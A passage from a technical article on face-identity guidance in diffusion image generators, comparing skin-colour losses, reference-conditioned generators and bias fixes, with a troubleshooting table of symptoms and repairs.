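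An encoder that captures more of the reference photograph also makes guidance copy more of it. If the encoder's output determines every pixel, strong guidance reproduces the whole photograph, including its pose, light and background. The ideal encoder would ignore exactly what the user wants to change, but few networks do, so a recogniser plus a small loss for skin or hair is usually easier to control. Averaging the target over several photographs of the person also reduces the influence of unusual lighting or an unusual hairstyle in any one of them.

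### Training the generator on reference images

Engineers can also train a generator to take the reference photograph as input. Shi and Fu mention IP-Adapter, which gives image features separate attention layers from the text, and ControlNet, which adds a branch to a frozen generator to handle inputs such as head poses. Other systems, such as Arc2Face, take a face-recognition embedding as input, so they keep many of the embedding's limits.

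A generator that receives features of the whole photograph has an advantage over a recognition loss because it can use skin colour whenever this helps to reconstruct the picture. Recognition training discourages features that vary between photographs of one person, while the generator's training loss has no such penalty. But if the reference and the target are the same photograph during training, the generator can learn to copy the light and the pose along with the face. With two different photographs of the same person, it has to learn which features carry over.

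This approach loses the main advantage of training-free guidance, because each new kind of input needs data and training. It also doesn't guarantee accurate skin tone, since MYSTIQUE's results were lightened. Balancing the training data doesn't necessarily remove bias either. Parihar and colleagues cite Perera and Patel's finding that diffusion models trained on balanced data still generated more light-skinned faces than dark-skinned ones.

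For most users of face-identity guidance, a skin-colour loss taken from the reference is the best place to start. It adds information about the right person, needs no training and has its own adjustable weight. A prompt is a sensible addition for hair and other features that are easy to describe.

### Matching the repair to the symptom

The symptoms in this table come from the tests described earlier: changing the reference, varying the guidance strength and measuring each group separately.

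| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recolouring the reference doesn't change the generated skin | The embedding ignores skin tone | Add a skin-colour loss or replace the encoder |
| A probe can predict the tone, but guided images don't follow it | The identity loss gives tone too little weight | Add a skin-colour loss or train a generator on the embedding |
| The face matches, but long hair or the neck is wrong | These areas lie outside the recogniser's crop | Describe them in the prompt or add a loss on the whole head |
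| Hair is right for typical people and wrong for unusual ones | The generator guesses from age and gender | Add a hair-colour loss or name the colour in the prompt |
| Every group comes out too light by a similar amount | Guidance that is too strong, or wording in the prompt | Lower the strength and test a plainer prompt |
| The loss is low, but people don't see the requested feature | Adversarial gradients | Use random augmentation or a robust guidance network |
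| Images look alike and exaggerate the requested feature | Errors in the estimated guidance | Use damping |
| Adding a hair or skin expert changes gender or facial shape | The expert relies on correlated features | Add a loss or prompt that holds the other feature in place |
| Two losses both stay high, or the face looks distorted | The prior rarely combines the requested features | Reduce the weights or use a generator with a broader prior |
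| Group shares change with the guidance strength | Guidance scores the groups differently | Equalise the scores, as StayFair does, or fix the strength |
| The batch is balanced, but individual portraits are wrong | The target applies to the batch, not the person | Set a target for each reference |
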